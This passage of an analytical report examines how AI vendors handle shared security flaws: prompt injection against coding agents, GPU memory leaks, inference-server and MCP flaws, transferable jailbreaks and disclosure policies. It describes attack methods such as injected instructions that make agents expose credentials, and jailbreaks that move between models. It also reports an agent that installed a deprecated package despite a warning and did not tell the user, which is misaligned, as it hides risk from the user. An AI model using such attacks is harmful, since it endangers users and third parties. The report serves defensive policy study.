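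Users also lose the chance to find out whether an attacker exploited the flaw before it was fixed. A fix prevents further thefts, but the owner of a stolen password still has to replace it, and has no reason to do so without knowing about the flaw. Guan advises Copilot users to check tasks they have already assigned for hidden instructions. Someone who had never heard of the attack would not do that, and the stolen data could be in a log that nobody normally reads.

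Vendors of hosted services typically reply that customers need no notice if they have nothing to install, and that an advisory would only cause alarm. A similar argument applies to software that updates itself. When a flaw affects several vendors, silence also has an advantage, because an advisory from Anthropic could have led attackers to Google's and GitHub's agents before those companies had responded.

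This reply is strongest for Copilot's agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. It is weak for the other two products in Comment and Control, because projects that use them can choose which version to run. Anthropic's change was also visible in the public code of its review tool, so staying quiet hid it more from busy users than from attackers who watch for such changes. Chrome and Edge update themselves, but Google's and Microsoft's BragJack flaws still got CVEs. These cases don't support a general exemption for products that update automatically. Even a fully hosted service should tell its customers when they may need to replace a password.

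A vendor worried about its rivals could embargo the advisory until they have fixed the flaw. But Guan had published the attack on all three agents by 15 April 2026, so the vendors no longer had that reason to stay silent.

### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

Despite their dispute, Guan and the vendors partly agreed. Guan wrote that prompt injection in these agents "is not a bug", because an agent has to read strangers' text to do its job. Guan compared it to phishing, which companies have fought for decades without eliminating. Anthropic said its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub called the exposure of credentials a known consequence of its design.

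The vendors treated the limitation as something to document and gradually reduce. Guan wanted public notice and far less powerful agents, with access only to the tools and secrets that a particular job requires. Anthropic instead blocked the one command used in the demonstration, and Guan pointed out that another common command gives the same result. A list of permitted tools avoids this problem because it blocks everything not on the list.

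Some security researchers think the field already reports too many prompt injections. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025) takes this position and observes that security teams at competing companies already share malware samples and vulnerabilities through separate channels. A single successful prompt is arguably more like a malware sample than a vulnerability, since an attacker can reword it in countless ways. Issuing a CVE for every wording would make the reports that users need to act on harder to find.

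A model's tendency to follow injected text is best considered separately from the damage that a product lets it do afterwards. No company has eliminated the tendency, but the damage depends on ordinary engineering decisions, such as whether a code reviewer can read the project's credentials, and a vendor can correct a wrong decision by a set date. The 24 CVEs for IDEsaster and Anthropic's CVE in August show that vendors can treat flaws that begin with prompt injection as vulnerabilities when the product gives the model too much power.

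Making the model more resistant to prompt injection helps, but much less against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Opening a GitHub issue takes almost no effort and can start an agent automatically, so even a filter that stops 99% of attacks may not protect a project for long. Removing the agent's access to credentials protects them however many times the attacker tries.

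The main objection to this approach is that it makes agents less capable. An agent that publishes software needs the password to do so. A company that restricts its agent may also lose customers to a rival that does not. This gives competing companies a reason to describe the danger as a general property of AI, for which no single vendor is responsible.

A 90-day disclosure deadline works reasonably well when the flaw is a bad engineering decision, and Google fixed Chrome in less time than that. A model's underlying tendency to follow injected instructions is still present after 90 days, so the finder must either publish an attack that works on several companies' products or keep waiting with no end date. Willison found that vendors had failed to fix an alarming number of the flaws Rehberger reported. After a report that attackers could hijack its Einstein agent, Salesforce told the finder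 that it does not provide timelines for fixes, and more than 90 days went by, according to mbgsec.

A vendor can also end the wait for a fix by declaring that the product works as intended. As with Green's report on encrypted reasoning, one company's rejection can then end the embargo for its rivals too. It would be better to tie the deadline to a specific change that each vendor can make, such as removing a credential, restricting a tool or publishing a warning. The finder could then publish on schedule without implying that anyone had solved prompt injection.

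Some design changes will still take longer than 90 days. On 14 May 2026, Weizman reported that a browser extension could use Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to an agent on another device, to run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and decided to retire the feature, aiming for the end of October. Weizman published the attack in *ThisBash Escape* on 4 November, 174 days after reporting it, and warned that other Claude features rely on the same design.

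## Flaws in hardware, code and protocols that rivals share

Competing AI companies depend on many of the same chips, open-source libraries and protocols. When one of these has a flaw, an AI company often cannot fix it alone, and the people who could fix it may consider it someone else's job.

### LeftoverLocals

Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU has a small, fast area called local memory, where programs store temporary data. In 2023 Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, found that some GPUs did not clear this memory when one program finished with it, so another program could read the data left there. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that this data could reveal a chatbot's replies.

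One affected chip, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total. An attacker could copy all of this memory after each step of the victim's calculation. The test model had about 33 layers, so a single query leaked roughly 33 × 5.5 MB, or 181 MB.

Most of this was intermediate arithmetic, but an attacker could recover the reply from the final layer, which was also the target in the attack on hidden widths. That layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix. The matrix was too large to copy from local memory, but the test model was public, so the attacker could download it. The list took up only about 4 KB, which was small enough to copy. With both, the attacker could repeat the calculation and read the reply with few mistakes.

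The attacker needed a program running on the victim's machine at the same time. Trail of Bits thought large cloud companies were unlikely to let customers share a GPU like this, but could not confirm it. To keep the demonstration simple, the team also replaced one routine in the chatbot software, llama.cpp, with its own version. The chips certainly leaked, but reading replies from the unmodified software would have taken more work than in the demonstration.

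Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later CERT/CC began contacting the major GPU makers, with a provisional publication date of 11 December. Some vendors asked for more time, and in November Trail of Bits moved the date to 16 January 2024, which gave the vendors 125 days in all.

| Chip maker | First answer | Position on 16 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 14 September | Still vulnerable, investigating mitigations |
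| Qualcomm | 15 September | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Apple | 13 January | Fixed in its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 laptop was still vulnerable when last tested |
| Imagination | No date given | Fix sent to customers in December |
| Nvidia | 29 September | Not affected |
| Arm | No date given | Not affected |
| Intel | None | No leak found in testing |

Apple did not answer repeated messages from CERT/CC, a well-known coordinator, until three days before publication, although some of its devices already had a fix by then.

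CERT/CC gradually brought in companies further down the supply chain, including Google and Microsoft. Trail of Bits had found no leak in the Imagination GPU it tested, but two days before publication Google reported that other Imagination GPUs did leak. A finder with one test device per maker can easily clear a vendor by mistake, and a company that ships many kinds of chip has more to test. Google also scheduled an update to ChromeOS, its laptop operating system, for the day the embargo ended. The update included mitigations for AMD's and Qualcomm's chips.

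Trail of Bits guesses that Nvidia was unaffected because academics had already found memory leaks in its GPUs, and notes that the earlier study examined only Nvidia's chips. If the guess is right, Nvidia's rivals could have read about the problem and tested their own products years before Sorensen did, much as the developers of other DNS servers could have copied a published defence in FIRST's example.

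An AI company had little chance of fixing this flaw well. It could have made its own GPU code erase local memory at the end of each step, but much of that code sits deep inside libraries that other people write. The chip maker, or whoever wrote the driver software that controls the chip, was much better placed to erase the memory. But one open-source driver for AMD's chips did so as a separate task, which meant an attacker's program could still run just before the memory was erased.

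The Khronos Group, an industry body that maintains the programming interfaces Vulkan and OpenCL, also took part. Vulkan's specification already required GPU software to respect an operating system's barriers between programs, so several makers were breaking a rule they had nominally accepted. Khronos said it was considering changes to its specifications and conformance tests. A test that every chip had to pass would have caught the flaw at all the makers, but Trail of Bits knew of no portable test for it.

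AMD has since created an operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears data between them, according to its bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*. This probably slows the GPU somewhat. Freexian, a company that supports outdated versions of the Debian operating system, has a tracking page, *CVE-2023-4969*, that lists firmware packages in two of those versions as still vulnerable to the flaw.

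### ShadowMQ

Companies serve large models to many users through inference servers, programs that take in requests and spread the work over multiple GPUs. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that anyone who could reach a connection used by Meta's Llama Stack could take over the server. Llama Stack's components exchanged messages through ZeroMQ, a common messaging library, without checking who had sent them, and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads.

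Oligo found almost the same lines of code in most of the other major inference servers. It published the full account in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

The flaw spread partly through copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang, an open-source server, opens with the words "Adapted from vLLM", the name of a rival open-source project. Modular had borrowed from both for its server, Max. Oligo has good evidence of copying among these three. For Meta and Nvidia, it reports nearly identical patterns but identifies no specific file that one took from another, and their engineers may have made the same mistake separately. ZeroMQ's Python library offers the unsafe method as a convenience, and its documentation contains little warning against it.

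| Software | CVE | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Added a check that each message comes from a sender with the right key |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with another safe format |
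| SGLang | None | Unfinished | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | Unfixed | None |

Copying code turns a vertical case into a horizontal one. If SGLang had loaded vLLM's code as a component, it could have received the fix through a new release of vLLM. SGLang had its own copy, so the fix to vLLM did not reach it. Tools that check a product's components against lists of CVEs are also little help, because a pasted file does not appear as a component. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to report flaws in components to whoever maintains them, but someone who finds a flaw in a pasted file may not know that the file was copied.

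The six projects also had no shared embargo. Meta's fix had been public for seven months when vLLM's and Nvidia's appeared, and for about 13 months when Oligo described SGLang's incomplete fix. Anyone who read Meta's advisory could have searched other public code for the same function. Oligo does not say when it reported the flaws, so it is unclear how much of the delay was the vendors' fault. Holding back Meta's fix until every project was ready would have been worse for Meta's users. But searching a handful of well-known projects for one function name takes very little time, and was best done before Meta published.

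Vendors could learn little from the severity ratings about how urgent the problem was. The Hacker News (2025) lists two scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, which are almost as far apart as the scores for Chrome and Edge in the BragJack case.

SGLang is the most troubling of the unfinished cases. Its own list of adopters includes xAI, Nvidia, Intel and Cursor, along with the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Any of them could contribute a proper fix to the project, but the company that did so would be using its own resources to protect its competitors. A large company can also shield its own servers behind a private network and leave the shared code as it is. Smaller users would then remain exposed to a flaw that no longer threatened the companies most able to fix it.

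Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of them clearly on working inference servers. Many unrelated programs also use ZeroMQ, so the number of vulnerable AI servers was probably much lower.

### The Model Context Protocol and OX Security's complaint

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools, in November 2024, and its competitors adopted it. An assistant gets access to a tool through a program called an MCP server. The server can run on a remote machine, but it is often a small program on the user's own computer, which the assistant starts by running a command from a settings file. This setup is called stdio because the two programs communicate through standard input and output.

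Most developers add MCP to a product with one of the project's software development kits (SDKs). The SDK runs whatever command it receives, then connects to the MCP server that the command starts. If the command does something else, the SDK reports an error, but only after the command has run. This is safe enough while the computer's owner writes the settings that supply the command, but dangerous when a product lets a stranger write them. That can happen, for example, through a web form that needs no password, or through prompt injection that makes a coding agent edit its own settings file.

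In April 2026 the security company OX Security described this as a critical flaw at the core of MCP. Its report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, lists more than 30 disclosures to individual projects and successful tests on six live services. The attack worked on the AI code editors Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, though only Windsurf could be taken over without any action by the user.

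The two large numbers in the title are poor measures of how many people were at risk. The download count includes repeated and automatic downloads, and a product that uses the SDK is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command. OX found about 7,000 servers reachable from the internet, and the 200,000 figure is an upper estimate.

OX had contacted Anthropic on 7 January. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes the replies, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how these servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". The makers of FastMCP, a popular toolkit for MCP, did not consider it a vulnerability, and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, said that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. Google treated the problem in Gemini CLI as a known issue and planned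 neither a CVE nor a fix. According to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*, Microsoft rejected a separate report on MCP software on the grounds that the software was working as intended.

OX told Anthropic it planned to publish, and Anthropic did not object. Anthropic later revised its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters with caution, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*.

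Because the SDKs did not change, OX had to approach each project separately. Of the ten products in its list of CVEs, three had a patch at publication, one had added a warning, and six were marked only as reported. SecurityWeek reports that more than ten serious flaws were patched, which may include some without CVEs. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, received OX's report on 11 January and acknowledged it on 18 March, after 66 days of repeated messages.

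### Alt Security's findings in November 2026

A second company, Alt Security, looked at MCP servers themselves and found dozens of flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that vendors had fixed the five flaws Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Of those five, three were in a tool for working with code repositories, one was in a server that lets assistants operate an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, and one was in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform.

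Alt Security is the only source for the count of open flaws, and outsiders can't check it while the reports are private. Some of the reports may have been only days or weeks old, so an open report doesn't necessarily mean the vendor was negligent. The researchers began by hand and then used an AI testing tool. One of them told Matthews that the work with the tool took three days. Vendors that receive reports at that speed will struggle to keep up, as open-source maintainers already do.

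The AWS flaw shows how the process can work when a server has a clear owner. Alt Security found a way past some of the server's authentication checks, and AWS published a bulletin on 27 October that thanked the finder and told users to upgrade. It was at least the third such bulletin for the same server in 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026), from March, described a way around limits on which files the server could access. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), from July, described a security policy that the server stopped enforcing if one startup step failed. Three flaws in about seven months reflects poorly on the server, but AWS's customers at least know which versions to replace.

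Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, told Matthews that the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the protocol, and did not blame any one company. This does not contradict OX's findings, because the two teams mostly looked at different things. Changing the stdio default would not repair a faulty authentication check in AWS's server, and it probably would not have helped the German web host Mittwald. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used a flaw in Mittwald's own MCP server to read customers' session tokens, which stand in for a password while someone is logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects.

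### Whether the protocol or each product should change

OX argues for changing the SDKs partly because so many projects are affected: it counts more than 200 open-source ones. If 95% of 200 projects restricted the command properly, ten would still be open to attack, whereas a change in the SDKs would eventually reach every project that kept its software up to date. The SDKs also give developers no warning that the command needs checking. SecurityWeek adds that AI tools now let people with little knowledge of security build these products, so more developers will miss the danger.

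Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, tried to guard against the danger by accepting only certain commands and removing special characters. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how researchers got past this filter in one step, because a program on the permitted list could start other programs.

Anthropic also has a good case. The function exists to start programs, and most programming languages have had similar functions for decades. The SDK cannot detect whether a command came from the computer's owner or a stranger, but the product's developer knows where its input comes from. Implementers can handle that input safely; SecurityWeek notes that GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests.

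The Flowise example also counts against one of OX's proposals, a list of permitted commands inside the SDKs. Many MCP servers start through general-purpose programs that can run almost anything, so a central list would have to either allow those programs or break many servers. OX's other suggestion, to let users choose only from complete commands the developer has written in advance, would be much safer. But users could no longer add servers the developer had not thought of, and the ability to do that is a large part of MCP's appeal.

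OX's most modest proposal is to make developers turn on a setting, labelled as dangerous, before the SDK will run arbitrary commands. Some developers would turn it on without thinking and their products would be no safer, but others would stop to consider where their commands came from. Existing products would need a small edit. The SDK would then be secure by default, whereas it currently runs whatever it receives unless the developer adds a safeguard. OX has the better argument on this narrow point, though a product that takes commands from strangers needs its own fix in any case.

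Changing the protocol's code also does not affect the registries where people find MCP servers. OX placed a test server with malicious behaviour in nine of 11 registries. Its follow-up study, described in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), found no vetting across 15,465 listed servers. OX wants registries to verify what they list. Neither Anthropic nor the developers of the AI products can do that for every registry.

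### Who governs the protocol now

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. OX sent its first report to Anthropic a month later. In April, both OX and ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* still described Anthropic as the protocol's maintainer. This understandable confusion made the dispute look more like a matter for one company than it was.

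Under the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, people who find flaws report them privately through GitHub. The project has SDKs for several programming languages, and they often share a flaw because they implement the same design. The maintainers who receive a report must find out which other SDKs are affected and coordinate with their maintainers, so that fixes and advisories come out together. FIRST recommends much the same to competing vendors, but they are free to ignore it, whereas the project can make this coordination routine because all the official SDKs belong to it. The policy does not cover the hundreds of products built on those SDKs.

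The policy also settles part of the argument with OX in Anthropic's favour. It warns that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine the programs at either end. Once someone chooses to start a malicious server, it can already run code on the computer, so the SDK does not try to defend against it.

A Security Interest Group, open to anyone, discusses threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and helps people who find flaws reach the right maintainer. It also works with the maintainers on shared security defaults, so it is now the obvious place to raise a proposal like OX's. The project's antitrust policy keeps competitively sensitive and non-public business information out of the discussions, so rivals can take part with little legal risk. Hen praised Anthropic for handing the protocol to an independent body.

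Even when a protocol sets a clear security rule, each server's developer has to write the check that enforces it. For example, the Model Context Protocol security guide forbids a server to accept a login token meant for another service and pass it on, because the other service may then trust a request it should refuse.

### Shared code that nobody maintains

In MCP's early days, Anthropic published a set of reference servers as examples for developers. The maintainers archived them in May 2025, but people still install them, often because an AI agent chose them. Glow Labs, the research team of the security company Glow, studied sessions in which coding agents had installed or suggested these servers. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its model's training data, according to *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*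 (Zorz, 2026). This figure does not measure how often agents choose outdated servers, because Glow looked only at sessions where that had happened. The pattern appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst lets an attacker use prompt injection to run any program on the developer's computer, even though the developer only allowed the agent to browse the web. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because the servers were archived. They said they would consider marking one package as deprecated so that people would see a warning. None of the four flaws has a CVE. Glow knew of no attacks, but people and agents had downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

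Maintainers can reasonably stop supporting old examples. A human developer would probably see the archive notice, but an agent may ignore it. In one session, an agent looked up the package, received a deprecation message, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Zorz that four groups could act. The package owners could repair the flaws, the only option that protects people who keep using the servers. The makers of coding agents could refuse to install deprecated packages, but each company's change would protect only its own users. AI developers could train their models on newer package names, though Cohen thought this too expensive to be likely. Security companies could try to stop the packages before they run.

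The second option looks the most practical because the package registry can already mark a package as deprecated, and an agent can easily check for that notice before installing the package. Anthropic has less excuse than its rivals for waiting, because it published the original servers, trains models that recommend them and makes agents that install them. It could therefore act in three of Cohen's four roles without anyone else's agreement.

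## Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too. Users carry out jailbreaks themselves, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider turns an agent against its user. The people a jailbreak puts at risk may never have used the product. Many vendors do not treat jailbreaks as security flaws.

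### Why jailbreaks transfer

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. The model generalises imperfectly from these examples, and a jailbreak exploits a case the model did not learn to refuse. Competing companies' models share many of these gaps because their training is similar.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on small open models, whose inner workings they could inspect, and found that the same inputs worked on commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The jailbreaks worked much less often on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suggested that OpenAI's models were easier targets because one of the small models was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Before publishing, they told the companies whose closed models they had attacked. They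 expected some of their examples to stop working as a result, but doubted that anyone knew how to solve the underlying problem.

CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, also describes jailbreaks that moved from small open models to leading ones. Such jailbreaks make an embargo harder to rely on, because someone who develops one on a downloaded model leaves no trace on any vendor's servers. Vendors therefore cannot tell how many other people already have it.

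A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well fail on another's, partly because companies put their own filters around their models. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. An attacker who wants dangerous information can use whichever model is weakest, so even the company with the best safeguards has a reason to care whether its rivals hear about a jailbreak.

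### Why disclosure rules fit jailbreaks badly

An ordinary vulnerability report identifies a product, a version and a fault. A jailbreak is much harder to define. It may work only for some harmful questions or only on some attempts, and a small change in wording may make it work again after a fix. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to know which companies to warn has to try it on each company's model, which may violate each company's terms of use.

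Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how much they unlock. Minor jailbreaks get a model to do something its developer blocks only as a precaution, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a wide range of them. The same technique could be universal on one company's model and minor on another's, so two companies may respond very differently to the same report and both be right.

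Fixes are also partial. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or replies. It can train a classifier to detect a new jailbreak, but a stricter classifier also blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how hard such prompts are to find, and a vendor can still make finding them much harder.

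Publishing a jailbreak also does less good than publishing most security flaws. People who might be harmed with a jailbroken model's help can't protect themselves by updating software or changing a password, as they could after reading about a browser flaw. Publication may put pressure on the model's vendor and inform governments, but the details are mainly useful to other researchers and to attackers.

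### CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks

In April 2025 CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks the way it handles other flaws that affect several vendors. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one reported by David Kuzsmar, which affected eight services, and one reported by Jacob Liddle, which affected seven of those eight. Each worked with almost the same wording on every service it affected, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own.

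| Company | CERT/CC's notice | Days before publication | Recorded statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Considered it a traditional jailbreak |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | None listed | – | None |

CERT/CC could reach five competitors on the same day, which few finders could do alone. But X had about a third as much time to prepare as those five companies, and Microsoft is not on the note's list of notified vendors, although the note lists Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks.

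CERT/CC recorded a statement from only one company, DeepSeek. The report apparently included what looked like the model's confidential instructions, and DeepSeek replied that the model had made them up. DeepSeek concluded that this was a jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability" and said it would keep improving its protections. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but the description above that entry includes DeepSeek among the affected services. The two are consistent only if a jailbreak can work on a product without counting as a vulnerability in it.

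The other six entries contain no statement, although according to the note, various vendors had provided statements and changed their services. Some of these six vendors may have fixed the problem without formally responding, but users can't tell which ones. This record is less informative than the one for Trojan Source.

### How many vendors accept jailbreak reports

DeepSeek's view is common among AI companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), published at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It is the most systematic evidence on what vendors accept.

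The three researchers, all at the University of Edinburgh, took their list of vendors from nine product categories maintained by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 policies or security contacts, of which 48 mentioned AI flaws. They divided the relevant text of those 48 into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. To check the labels, two of them separately labelled 100 passages and agreed closely. They also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to the policies since 2018.

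Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups.

| Approach | Vendors | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Explains how to report AI flaws, or offers a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Accepts security reports but does not mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Has no channel for reports (96 vendors) or rejects AI flaws (7 vendors) |

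Few vendors refuse outright to take reports of AI flaws. Most vendors classed as restrictive have no way to receive a report of any kind. Vendors with no policy on AI flaws may still fix them. The code editor Cursor had no such policy, but it patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

Vendors were much less likely to accept reports of jailbreaks than of AI flaws in general. Only 11 of the 264 vendors mentioned jailbreaks. Eight of those excluded them, and three, or about 1% of the sample, explicitly accepted them.

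| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, but they show a fairly clear pattern. Vendors usually accept reports of flaws that threaten customers' data or the vendors' own trade secrets, whereas jailbreaks mostly threaten other people. Model extraction, which includes copying a model's weights, as Carlini and colleagues did in part, threatens the vendor directly, and reports of it are accepted under all but one of the policies that mention it.

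The vendors gave several reasons for excluding various AI flaws. Eight wanted evidence of a measurable security impact, seven described the behaviour as expected, and five objected that the results were hard to reproduce. OpenAI argued that model safety problems "cannot be fixed directly". Google wrote that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to mitigate fully.

Piao and colleagues count Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among nine proactive vendors they call "active supporters", because these companies explain their rules clearly and encourage reports on AI. But clearly explained rules can still exclude jailbreaks. The study covers policies only up to August 2025, before Anthropic opened its programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

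### Terms at five leading companies

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several leading models faces different terms for reporting it at each company. Some companies require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the finder from revealing the work. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the terms at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic publishes most of its own terms.

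| Company and type of jailbreak | Where to report it | Secrecy | Telling a second vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Bounty, by application | NDA covers prompts, replies and findings | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic, for biological threats | Bounty, by application, or a public form | NDA for the bounty, even after a fix | Not clearly allowed for bounty members |
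| Anthropic, for cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open programme, unpaid | No NDA, but the finder coordinates timing | Allowed |
| Anthropic, for anything else | Email | No NDA | Encouraged |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No jailbreak programme | No specific terms |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme | No jailbreak programme | No specific terms |
| xAI | Email | No jailbreak programme | No specific terms |

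Anthropic makes two requests of people who find security flaws, and the two can conflict. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each one, and promises never to restrict reports about other services. Anthropic repeated the promise in the May 2026 terms of its public security bounty. In both documents, it also asks finders not to tell third parties about a flaw in Anthropic's systems without written notice or confirmation. A finder could satisfy both requests by telling OpenAI about the flaw in ChatGPT without mentioning Claude.

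The bounty for biological threats has much stricter disclosure rules. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a confidential set of harmful questions in detail. Participants get free access to a test version of the model, and Anthropic grades their reports against an internal rubric. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside it, including one Anthropic has already fixed. The terms make no exception for telling a rival whose model has the same weakness.

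The order in which a finder acts can matter more than the severity of the jailbreak. Telling every affected company before signing anything is probably safest, but Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, so a finder might worry that reporting to a rival first would forfeit the bounty. Bounties created a similar problem with Trojan Source by giving finders who wanted to be paid a reason to bring in CERT/CC late.

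Legal protection is also uncertain. Safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found some form of it in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, but the same policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. The promise also doesn't cover account suspension, which is probably the more immediate worry for someone whose tests look like misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers may have no clear protection when a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme.

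### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, where the company's bounty rules direct reports about its models. He included screenshots of several harmful replies, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

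Ten months had passed by August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, published their essay. xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing does not know whether to keep waiting, write again or warn someone else.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that many AI companies have no official route for jailbreak reports, that those with one often demand silence, and that companies do their own grading of reports by rules outsiders cannot see. They argue that a company has a reason to play down a successful jailbreak because it may already have boasted about how well its model withstands attack. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and has contacts at others, but he reports that even these companies dispute how severe a jailbreak is and set their own timetables for fixes.

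Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers anyone a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. The essay therefore overstates when it says that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the form does not cover the other three kinds of weapon, and Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI shows why a reporting address alone is not enough.

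The two writers also suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear of being sued, since a record that they knew of a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is possible, but the writers have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence. Ignoring reports would also be legally risky, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and a court might judge a company that ignored a detailed warning more harshly than one that tried to fix the problem.

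Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies accept reports all year, publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. The companies' NDAs would still keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential, but would let finders notify governments and every affected company, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive the reports. FAR.AI finds jailbreaks and would benefit from some of these changes, but so would finders with no contacts inside the companies.

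### The case for secrecy

A company has good reasons to keep a dangerous jailbreak from the public. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could help anyone who reads about it, and its publication can't be undone. Since most fixes block a technique only partly, even an old jailbreak may help someone develop a new one. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's decision to cover resolved jailbreaks in its NDA. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may also still work on a competitor's model.

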